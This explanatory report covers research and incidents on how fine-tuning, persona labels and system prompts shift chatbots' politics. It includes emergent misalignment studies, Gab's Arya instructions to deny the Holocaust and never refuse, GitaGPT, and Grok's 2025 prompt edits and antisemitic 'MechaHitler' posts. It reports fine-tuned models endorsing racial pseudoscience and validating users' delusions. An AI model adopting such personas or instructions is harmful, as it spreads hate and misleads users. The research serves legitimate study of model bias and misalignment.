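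On the first three measures, the balanced model moved a little to the right, and the left- and right-economics models ended up on either side of it. Relative to the balanced model, the right-leaning answers shifted the model by about −0.15 and the left-leaning answers by about +0.25. But on the Political Compass, the balanced model ended up further right than the right-economics model, so that test provides no evidence that right-leaning academic answers move the model further right than economics answers in general.

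Graham and colleagues say the balanced model moved because even balanced economics is to the right of GPT-4.1. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 starts so far left on this test that fine-tuning would often pull it towards the middle. Kamal and colleagues' mathematics problems make this second explanation hard to dismiss.

The effect of the country-music answers is too large for either explanation. The model trained on them moved from deep in the test's left-libertarian quarter to +3.38 on the economic axis and +6.10 on the social one, which is right-wing and authoritarian. Graham and colleagues also gave the models the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German quiz that matches voters to parties. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens. The country-music model agreed most with the AfD (89%), the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. It was trained in English but took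 the quiz in German, so the stance carried over to another language and another country's politics. The right-economics model still agreed most with the Greens, at 75%, down from the original's 86%.

### How far to trust the judges

GPT-4.1 judged its own fine-tuned copies. To check its scores, the researchers had three other models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the same answers from the economics models. The judges' scores matched closely on which categories moved and in which direction, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but differed on the size of the shifts. GPT-4o put the right-economics model's average shift at −0.14 and the left-economics model's at +0.24, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 put them at −0.21 and +0.15. These scores therefore can't show which side's answers had the stronger effect.

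As with Anthropic's two judges, agreement doesn't rule out shared errors. The researchers told the judge that many of the questions are not about conventional politics, and asked it to look for implicit signals such as individual or collective framing. A judge following these instructions may score an answer about commuting as right-leaning because it mentions self-reliance. Without seeing the researchers' left and right labels, six models from six companies matched them in 92% of judgements on the forced-choice options and music answers. But these are also language models, and the researchers acknowledge that people might agree less.

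The forced-choice test needs no judge, since a program records the letter the model picks, but the order of the options affects the results. Models are often more likely to pick whichever option comes first, and fine-tuning changed the strength of this bias. The right-economics model picked the left-leaning option 62% of the time when it came first and 23% when it came second. The table above gives averages over both orders, which removes the bias from the totals. Still, an ideology should hold across wordings, and reversing the order changed the right-economics model's majority choice on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the original model and 4% for the left-economics model.

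### Five examples in the prompt

A user can also give a model a few one-sided answers in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in a system prompt that told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random draws of examples.

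On new economics questions, putting five one-sided economics answers in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples shifted the answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples shifted them by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On the ten other categories, left-leaning examples produced about three-quarters of the shift that fine-tuning did, but right-leaning examples produced almost none. This may be because GPT-4.1 already leans left, and five answers about economics are not enough to overcome that on other subjects.

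The researchers recommend few-shot prompting as a cheap way to preview which direction fine-tuning will push a model. This would have worked well for the left-economics model but would have been misleading for the right-economics model, at least on criminal justice, where prompting moved the answers left by about 0.1 and fine-tuning moved them right by about 0.3. The comparison also favours fine-tuning, because the trained model had 200 examples and the prompted one had five. All 200 would fit in GPT-4.1's prompt, and testing this would show how much of the gap comes from the training itself.

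### Extreme answers

Average shifts of 0.2 could mean the model had become mildly conservative or mildly progressive. To check for extremism, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts that invite hard-right views, such as racial pseudoscience and antisemitism, and 85 that invite hard-left ones, such as excuses for communist atrocities. A judge scored each answer from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

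The original model scored 0.09 on the hard-right test, compared with 0.28 for the right-economics model and 0.65 for the country-music model. On the hard-left test, the original scored 0.11 and the left-economics model 0.37. In some of the worst answers, the right-economics model attributed racial inequality to differences between groups in skills and inherited traits, and the left-economics model argued that redistribution usually requires violence or the threat of it. The country-music model endorsed an antisemitic claim about political power. Many of the prompts were leading, but some only asked for an opinion of a group of people.

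The slant of the training answers seems to explain only part of the right-economics model's hard-right score. The balanced economics model also scored 0.28 on the hard-right test, and the right-economics model scored higher on the hard-left test (0.31) than on the hard-right one. In a rerun of the hard-right test with more answers per prompt, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced one 0.29 and the right-economics one 0.40. The balanced model, whose training answers had no intended lean, therefore showed more than half of the right-economics model's increase. Fine-tuning is known to weaken a model's safety training whatever the data, and that probably explains much of the increase. The rest, and most of the country-music model's score, seems to come from the slant.

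Another 40 prompts came from imaginary users with dangerous delusions, for example about stopping medical treatment. The judge scored how firmly each model pushed back. The original model scored 0.74, the accurate wellness writer's model 0.58 and the supplement model 0.59. The model trained on false food advice scored 0.10, so it went along with almost everything. None of these training files mentions delusions. A company could easily have uploaded the supplement file to train a sales assistant.

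### Dilution, mathematics and a second model

Companies seldom train on one subject alone. Graham and colleagues repeated the economics training with 200 everyday requests, such as coding and household tasks, mixed in with the 200 economics answers. The left-economics model's average shift fell by half, to +0.10, and was still significant in all ten categories. The right-economics model's average shift fell to −0.02, with significant shifts only on the environment and science, and its extremity score on the hard-right test dropped from 0.40 to 0.22. The original GPT-4.1 had written the answers to the everyday requests, so half of the examples trained the model to keep writing as it already did. That may be why the added requests weakened the training more in the right-economics model, which had moved against GPT-4.1's original lean.

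The training barely changed most of the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The original model got 94.6% right, and all the others stayed within one percentage point of that except the one trained on false food advice, which fell to 78.4%. This meets the condition that general ability should survive, but only on this one test. The researchers did not publish results for coding or factual knowledge.

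They also repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The left-leaning answers moved it by +0.09 and the right-leaning ones by −0.04, but the balanced answers moved it further right, by −0.06. In the forced-choice test, however, the models fell in the expected order. The right-economics model made left-leaning choices 21% of the time, the balanced one 32%, the original 39% and the left-economics one 46%. The replication supports the leftward effect well, but whether it supports the rightward effect depends on which measure is used.

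### Does the model infer a speaker?

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, and then answers other questions as that person would. Economists who write sceptically about capital taxes also tend to have particular views on crime and the environment. If the model learned that pattern in pretraining, making the economics answers more probable may also make those other views more probable.

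Their evidence for this comes from reading the answers. The right-economics model went along with racial pseudoscience when a question put it in academic terms but resisted conspiracy theories, as a certain kind of professor might. The model trained on false food advice accepted any challenge to the mainstream, from left or right. However, people who look for a character behind a set of answers can easily find one, and the researchers say the cause is still unknown.

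In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. He predicted in advance that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, as they should if the model inferred what kind of person would give such answers. The prediction failed. Both copies changed their answers to nine political questions, but mostly in the same way and in no clear partisan direction. For example, both expressed more support for gun rights, and both often gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE the lowest possible rating. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the model to express opinions, or made it less coherent.

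The country-music result can be reconciled with this. Terry's training answers were only the names of teams, and plenty of liberals support Southern teams. The country fan's answers also express attitudes, such as a complaint about filthy lyrics and praise for real instruments, from which a reader can infer far more about the speaker. If this is right, training on a narrow dataset will affect a model's other answers in a predictable direction only when the dataset's answers contain such clues. But this is an explanation after the fact, and the two experiments used different base models and tests.

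Other researchers have looked inside models for something that could link their answers on economics to their answers on crime. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models on openly political answers about six topics, making a left-wing and a right-wing version of each model for each topic. They compared the two versions by the activity of individual neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. About 4% of the neurons differed strongly on all six topics, and the researchers call these general political neurons. Under 1% were specific to one topic.

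To test whether these neurons affect the answers, they copied the neurons' activity from a right-leaning version into the original model while it was writing. Copying the general neurons' activity moved the answers right on every topic, while copying that of the topic-specific ones mainly affected their own topic. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by about 20% on average, by their measure, and freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. In one model, freezing the general neurons halved the spread from training on crime but barely reduced the spread from training on science.

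Political topics share some neurons inside a model, and fine-tuning on one topic changes them. But most of the spread to other topics remained after those neurons were frozen, so either the method misses many of the relevant neurons or the effect also spreads in other ways. The shared neurons could also encode a left–right scale without representing a speaker.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, found signs that such a scale exists before any political fine-tuning. They studied the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Simple classifiers using the output of a single head could distinguish liberal from conservative statements with up to 90% accuracy. The researchers selected the 256 heads whose classifiers were most accurate, a quarter of the total, and calculated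 the difference between each head's average output for liberal and for conservative text. Adding or subtracting that difference while the model was answering moved its Political Compass scores in the chosen direction without changing its weights.

The directions came from English text but also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But when Gurgurov and colleagues steered the model towards liberal answers in Turkish, the number of unusable replies to the test's 62 propositions rose from under one to about 33. This kind of steering shows that a single change can shift a model's answers on many topics at once, but not that training on economics answers produces that change.

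The best evidence for an inferred speaker comes from research on harmful behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and the model began to recommend crimes and violence in answer to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, so it must have depended on the apparent intentions of whoever was supplying the code.

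In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and found one that responds to toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. Some of the reasoning models they trained mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

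Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether such a persona must exist before training starts. He compared Qwen2.5-14B's internal activity on identical text under system prompts that described the speaker as reckless or careful, and used the difference to identify a small set of directions in that activity. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The result comes from one model, and the blocking also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which could explain why misalignment did not spread to other answers.

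The form of the training text also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features of this kind to stories about villains and domination in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from those stories reliably made models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not. Graham and colleagues' think-tank texts were written by people and still had an effect, perhaps because they were already questions and answers.

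Some of these results may be less solid than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples largely because those examples differed in length from the bad ones. With the lengths equalised, the models could be pushed back and forth repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. This casts some doubt on how easily 200 harmless examples would repair a model in general. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that reported misalignment rates depend on the judge, the questions and the cut-off score, and that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. Nadaf's judge, for instance, used only about ten different scores, so his misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Graham and colleagues' averages are less affected because they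 have no cut-off.

Domingues and colleagues' control models, trained on good answers to the same questions, showed almost no misalignment. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, the balanced economics answers served as the control, and they did shift the model. A persona therefore explains the political shifts less completely than it explains emergent misalignment. A direct test would be to find the directions in a model that represent a right-wing speaker, block them, train the model on the right-leaning economics answers, and check that it still learns the economics. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4.1 because its weights are closed. They could do it with Gemma-3, but its rightward shift is so small that there would be little to block.

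## Chatbots sold for an ideology or a creed: Arya, RightWingGPT and GitaGPT

Graham and colleagues produced a political lean with training files that hardly mentioned politics. Others have deliberately built chatbots with a viewpoint and advertised them as such. RightWingGPT was a researcher's demonstration, Arya is the default chatbot of a far-right social network, and GitaGPT is a name shared by several chatbots that answer questions in the voice of the Hindu god Krishna.

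### RightWingGPT and its successors

David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, built RightWingGPT in early 2023 as a warning. ChatGPT had scored left of centre on 14 of the 15 political questionnaires he gave it, and he wanted to show how cheaply someone could build a chatbot that leaned right. He started from Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to the one behind ChatGPT (Rozado 2023, *Danger in the Machine*). He fine-tuned it on 354 right-leaning answers to questionnaire items and 224 longer answers to political questions, though an earlier post of his, quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, gives 489 longer answers. He edited the answers by hand and drew partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Another OpenAI model then reworded the examples to bring the set to about 5,000, according to Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT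 to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*. The computing cost less than $300, including trial runs.

RightWingGPT consistently scored right of centre on questionnaires that Rozado had kept out of the training data. This is weaker evidence of a general ideology than it sounds, because political questionnaires ask about much the same things. Rozado had also deliberately trained the model to favour traditional families, low taxes, bigger defence budgets and patriotism, and to trade some civil liberties for protection from crime. A model that has learned an answer about taxes from one questionnaire doesn't have to generalise far to answer a similar question on another. Generalising from Graham and colleagues' economics answers to prisons and parenting was a much bigger step.

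Rozado never released that model. A year later he made three more from GPT-3.5 Turbo, training them on far more text (Rozado, 2024, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*). He also had GPT-3.5 Turbo write answers with the lean he wanted and added them to each training set.

| Model | Main sources | Passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
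| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by writers such as Sowell and Scruton | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Training LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT cost about $2,000 in total, according to *How Chatbots Became Political*. On a battery of 11 questionnaires, RightWingGPT moved right, LeftWingGPT moved left by a similar amount, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre. The prompts placed neutral, randomly varied wording around each question and included no instruction to answer as a conservative or a progressive, so the lean must have come from the changed weights.

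Unlike the other two models, DepolarizingGPT was tuned to give moderate answers. A model can score near the centre because its answers are moderate or because its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out, and Rozado thinks the first is true here. But DepolarizingGPT also reflects a particular viewpoint. Its training text came from one think tank and one book with a theory of how to integrate left and right, so a user who asks about abortion or immigration gets an answer based on that theory. A public website let people put a question to all three models and compare the answers.

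Rozado tested only the politics of these models, and he worked in English. He did not check whether they could still do mathematics or hold a position when a user argued back.

### Arya's instructions

Andrew Torba founded the social network Gab in 2016. It has attracted conspiracy theorists, Christian nationalists and people banned from larger platforms. In January 2024 it launched Gab AI, a collection of chatbots with Arya as the default. Torba argued that every chatbot carries its creators' bias, that the creators at the big companies are mostly leftists, and that their worries about safety had made the products "effectively useless". He told WIRED that his own platform was unbiased and uncensored because it allowed views that dispute the mainstream.

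Arya's instructions left less room for other views. *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* (Gilbert, 2024) reports that Arya, when prompted, listed instructions to believe the false claims that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. The list also told it to oppose vaccines and to say "illegal aliens". In April 2024 a forum user called mozz posted a longer version. It first tells Arya to be an "unbiased, and impartial assistant" that offers several viewpoints on any topic, then lists fixed beliefs about race, sex, vaccines and history. It also tells Arya to avoid words like "however", never to mention being an AI and never to refuse a request.

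This text is probably genuine, although a chatbot can make up instructions when asked for them. Another user in the same thread reported getting the same response, and several of the beliefs match those Gilbert had obtained two months earlier.

Arya's instructions contradict one another, since it cannot present several viewpoints on climate change and also give one conclusive answer without a "but". The rule against refusing can also conflict with the ideology, because Arya would have to write an essay praising vaccines if a user asked for one. Nobody seems to have published a test of how it responds to counter-arguments, but little in these instructions would make it maintain its position.

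When WIRED asked Arya whether climate change was real, the chatbot replied that climate change was "a scam", the word used in its instructions. This answer shows that the model can follow instructions, but not what it would write about topics they don't mention, such as rent control or trade with Japan.

A little evidence on that comes from the summer of 2025, when Gab let users of X summon Arya by tagging it in a post. FCAS's *Gab AI*, an analysis by an American foundation that campaigns against antisemitism, counted more than 56,000 replies within a few weeks. About a quarter of Arya's posts touched on antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel. The examples include a reply that treated the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as a false-flag operation and others about the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Neither subject appears in the 2024 list, so Arya may have extended its assigned beliefs to new material.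 But Gab could have changed the instructions by then, and many users asked leading questions.

Torba made a stronger claim that summer in an email to Gab's users, which FCAS quotes. He wrote that no other model landed reliably in the "right-wing quadrant" of the Political Compass. This would matter if true, because most of the test's 62 propositions are unrelated to the beliefs in the published instructions. But the email gives no scores, and the compass has two right-hand quadrants, one libertarian and one authoritarian. Arya also wouldn't be the first, since Rozado's model had already moved to the right on the same test.

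Outsiders don't know how Gab made Arya. WIRED could not establish which language model it ran on in 2024. FCAS says in one place that the model learned from posts on Gab, and in another that there is no public information about its training. The second statement seems safer. Torba calls Arya "our own model", which could mean a model trained from scratch, a fine-tuned copy of someone else's, or someone else's model with a system prompt added. Outsiders have seen only Arya's instructions, which could have produced the answers WIRED got without any special training.

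The owner of the fringe forum 8kun was trying at the time to train a chatbot on the site's own posts. WIRED found its answers practically incoherent, which suggests that this method is less promising. On Arya's reach, Torba told the magazine that the platform was gaining 100,000 users a week and, when asked for evidence, replied that he was the chief executive. The Antisemitism Research Center still described Gab AI as a fringe tool in 2025.

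### How far a two-word label goes

If Arya is an ordinary model with unusual instructions, it matters how much instructions alone can change a model's answers. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran what is probably one of the largest experiments on this. They took 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker interested in diplomacy, and had seven open-weight models answer the Political Compass Test as each of them. They then repeated the test twice, adding "right-authoritarian" to every description in one run and "left-libertarian" in the other, and collected more than 260 million answers in total.

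Without a label, the answers stayed mostly in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, whichever character the model was impersonating. The larger models covered more of the compass. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters reached 14% of it across all its characters, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion reached 49%.

The labels had a much stronger effect. The table shows the average change in score, where a plus sign means a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

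| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
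| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

A change of 7 points is more than a third of the test's scale. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics moved GPT-4.1 by about 4.4 points on the economic axis and 1.5 on the social one, though the comparison is rough because the models are different. The model has to supply opinions on the 62 propositions from what it learned in training about the kind of person the label describes, because the label itself contains none.

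The left-libertarian label shifted the models less, probably because they were already left-libertarian and had less room to move. In three of the four small models, it even moved the economic score to the right. Bernardelle and colleagues don't explain why. Small models may respond more to "libertarian", which in American usage suggests free markets, than to "left".

The wording of the instructions also mattered, but a model's size did not predict how much. When the researchers reworded the unlabelled instructions without changing their meaning, Mistral's average position moved by about 1.6 points, roughly the effect of the left-libertarian label. The small and large versions of Qwen 2.5 both moved by only about 0.3 points, while Llama 3.1 moved by 0.7 in its 70B version and 0.6 in its 8B version. In the large models, these changes are small compared with the 5 to 7 point shift under the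 right-authoritarian label. A brief trial with GPT-5.1 showed a similar response to the labels.

These results come from forced choices in English on a well-known questionnaire that may have been in the models' training data. A model that answers "strongly agree" when playing a right-authoritarian filmmaker might hedge much more in an essay, or drop the role after a few objections. Bernardelle and colleagues did not test either possibility, and they describe the labels as deliberately extreme.

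Descriptions without a label also had a political effect. When the researchers sorted the characters by theme, those connected with business answered to the right of the model's average and those connected with history answered to the left. Most of the difference came from a few propositions, such as whether it is regrettable that drinking water has become a branded product. Some of the descriptions mention politics (one is of a socialist historian), so occupation doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who gives a chatbot a character for non-political reasons may also give it a political leaning, which is a problem for chatbots that speak as gods.

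### Making a model speak for a scripture

In February 2023 Sukuru Sai Vineet, a 23-year-old Google employee in Bengaluru, launched GitaGPT as a weekend project. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer personal questions from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture of 700 verses, and greeted users with "What troubles you, my child?" At least four rivals soon followed, as Ali, in *When Bhagavad Gita Goes GPT, What Happens to Priests?* (2023), recounts. Muslims got QuranGPT the same spring, and it crashed under the traffic within hours, according to Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*

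To build one of these chatbots, a developer starts with a finished model, which very probably learned the Gita in several translations during pretraining, and tells it to answer as Krishna or from the text. Software can also search a translation for verses that resemble the user's question and paste them into the prompt. The model then writes an answer that combines the verses with what it had already learned. Some developers also fine-tune the model. News reports often describe these chatbots as "trained on" a scripture, but the Gita's 700 verses are far too few to teach a model to write. A machine-learning consultant told Ali that the simple version would cost less than $10 to build, plus $5 to $10 a month to run.

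Within months, Gita chatbots were giving answers that condoned violence. The news site Rest of World found this in 2023, as did Ali's colleagues at the Indian outlet The Quint, who tried more than 120 prompts. Vineet's chatbot wrote that disbelievers are "doomed to destruction". Another GitaGPT, made by a business student named Vikas Sahu, wrote in Krishna's voice that killing to protect dharma, or sacred duty, is justified.

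Vineet blamed the setting of the Gita, in which Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a battle against his own relatives. In a narrow sense, such answers are faithful to the source. But Krishna is advising a warrior on a battlefield, while the chatbot gives the same advice to someone typing on a phone. Aaryaa Joshi, a researcher on Hinduism whom Ali interviewed, objected that each verse has four parts and that nobody can take one part alone and claim the religion permits killing. Commentators have argued for centuries over how to read these passages, but the chatbot answers in a paragraph as if the matter were settled. Vineet told Ali that he had not consulted any scholars.

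The Quint found that most of the Gita chatbots gave positive answers about Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation. One of them described the RSS as treating all beings as equal, which is close to what Krishna says of himself in the Gita. The scripture contains nothing about Modi or the RSS. The consultant explained that the underlying model's general knowledge gets into the answers unless the developer blocks off-topic questions, which is tedious work that many skip. The Krishna role may also have contributed, if the model associates a Hindu god with Hindu nationalism as Bernardelle and colleagues' models associated business with free markets. Asking GPT-3 the same questions without the role would have helped to separate the two explanations.

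Sahu's GitaGPT is still running. He told the BBC's *People are using AI to talk to God* (2025) that the answer about killing made him realise "how serious it was", and that he had since fine-tuned the model and added guardrails. By August 2026 the free service offered animated avatars of Krishna, and Sahu said he trusted it because it rests on the word of God. "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" he asked in AP's *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026). But when a developer decides which of Krishna's apparent endorsements of violence users may see, as Sahu did, the chatbot gives the developer's reading of the Gita.

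Other chatbots now work from the teachings of a living person, who can object to a bad answer. The Indian guru Sadhguru has an app that draws on a database of his teachings, and the American self-help author Deepak Chopra has a "Digital Deepak". One company charges $1.99 a minute for video calls with an AI Jesus, The Durango Herald reported in 2026. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor at a Catholic seminary, told AP that such chatbots are too eager to agree with users, whereas a spiritual teacher has to be able to disagree. The condition about pushback applies here too, because a chatbot that gives way to every unhappy user isn't holding to a creed.

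### Playing a part

Set against the four conditions for an ideology, the evidence is patchy.

| | Untrained or unmentioned topics | Wordings and languages | Pushback | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightWingGPT | Right-leaning on new questionnaires, but on familiar subjects | Held up under varied prompts in English | No test | No test |
| Arya | A few replies on X and the founder's claim | No test | No test; its orders never to refuse work against it | No test |
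| Gita chatbots | Opinions on politicians, with no basis in the text | No test | No test | No test |
| Models with a political label | Large shifts on 62 propositions | Most models fairly steady in English, but tested without the label | No test | No test |

The labelled models in the bottom row were given no positions to repeat, yet they answered every question in character. A chatbot that is only playing a part can therefore give opinions on questions its instructions never mention, so such opinions alone don't show that it has absorbed the ideology.

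Removing a chatbot's instructions can show whether its politics depend on them. Rozado's fine-tuned models showed their lean even when the prompt gave them no role. Bernardelle and colleagues' models, playing the same characters without a political label, gave answers that mostly placed them in the left-libertarian quadrant. A label leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect should end when someone deletes it. Outsiders can't remove Arya's system prompt, but they can make a similar comparison using the left-wing characters that Gab's platform also offered. One of these, Far-Left Helen, described Gab and Torba as part of a far-right extremist movement that promotes bigotry. If Helen and Arya run on the same model, which is likely but unconfirmed, then their politics come from the instructions, and Gab could reverse them by editing a few paragraphs.

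## Grok: shifting a chatbot's politics by rewriting its instructions

xAI rewrote Grok's instructions several times in 2025. Elon Musk's company launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that he considered left-leaning. Grok has its own app, but it also answers in public on Musk's social network X when someone tags it in a post, so users could quickly see what each edit did.

### February to July 2025

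In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it show its thought process. The output referred to an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

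Neowin reported that the next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Someone got round xAI's review process and altered the instructions for the bot on X. When users asked about baseball, animals or taxes, Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk was also promoting. xAI called the edit unauthorised but didn't name the person responsible. It promised stricter checks and started publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

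The edit controlled the subject of Grok's answers better than their stance. When asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok instead discussed the genocide claim. It called the claim "highly debated" but added that South African courts and officials had called it imagined.

In June, Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated. Soon afterwards, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

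On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took the bot offline and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

Willison at first blamed that line and the one about biased media. On 12 July, xAI instead said that an update to software outside the language model had brought back old code for 16 hours, which made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The company had experimented with removing instructions to find the ones responsible, and Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. These instructions led Grok to add hate speech to threads that already contained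 it.

The timing supports xAI's account, since the published line had been in place for about two days before the posts, and Grok 4's instructions still included it on 11 July. But the programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt update, given how other models behave. None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. The antisemitism had to come from the model's training, much as Bernardelle and colleagues' models produced opinions to fit a two-word label, and Grok's safety training was too weak to stop it. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and a chatbot that adopts each user's views can't stick to its owner's ideology, or any other, for long.

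### 41 questions and five sets of instructions

*The New York Times* tested how the edits had affected less extreme answers. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the connection that lets other software use the model. They recreated older versions of the chatbot by adding the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. They asked the questions repeatedly and analysed thousands of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

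| Version | Instructions | Example or effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Don't defer automatically to mainstream authority or media | Declined to say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Treat media viewpoints as biased; politically incorrect claims allowed | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Permission for politically incorrect claims withdrawn | Said there are "potentially infinite" genders |
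| 11 July | Be more independent; don't blindly trust mainstream media | Called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two |
| 15 July | Earlier prompt restored, with politically incorrect claims allowed again | – |

Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot. By 11 July, the edits to Grok's instructions had moved its answers right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, including taxes. But on about a third of the questions, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, the answers had moved left, FlowingData (2025) reports. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the political gap between Grok's answers on different subjects had widened.

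The instructions may have had this uneven effect because they don't state any positions. A model told to distrust the media and think independently must rely on what it learned in training, which may lean right on one subject and left on another. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. An instruction that listed the desired answers, like Gab's, would have a more predictable effect on those topics, but would also make the bias obvious to anyone who read it.

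The edits also overshot in both directions. Heise reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok markedly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. That update was probably the 8 July version in the table.

The method is good because it changes the instructions and keeps the model the same. Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so comparing old and new posts on X would have mixed the effects of the new model and the new instructions. But the recreated versions are only as accurate as the prompts the reporters used. Willison found that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, had never appeared in the published prompts. If the reporters relied on those, their version for early July was incomplete. The Decoder also doesn't explain how the reporters scored an answer as left or right, or how far the answers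 moved, so a slight change of emphasis may count as much as a reversal.

The reporters also tested a business version of Grok without xAI's public instructions, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The comparison shows that much of the public Grok's slant came from its instructions. Nobody outside Gab could make the same comparison with Arya.

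A model that is similar to ChatGPT isn't necessarily in the political centre, though. For *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, the software company Promptfoo asked four models 2,500 political questions through their APIs and scored the answers from 0 (far right) to 1 (far left). Grok 4 averaged 0.655, compared with 0.745 for GPT-4.1, 0.718 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.646 for Claude Opus 4. So without xAI's public instructions, Grok seems to have had the same mild left lean as its competitors. Its scores also varied more than those of the other three.

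### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

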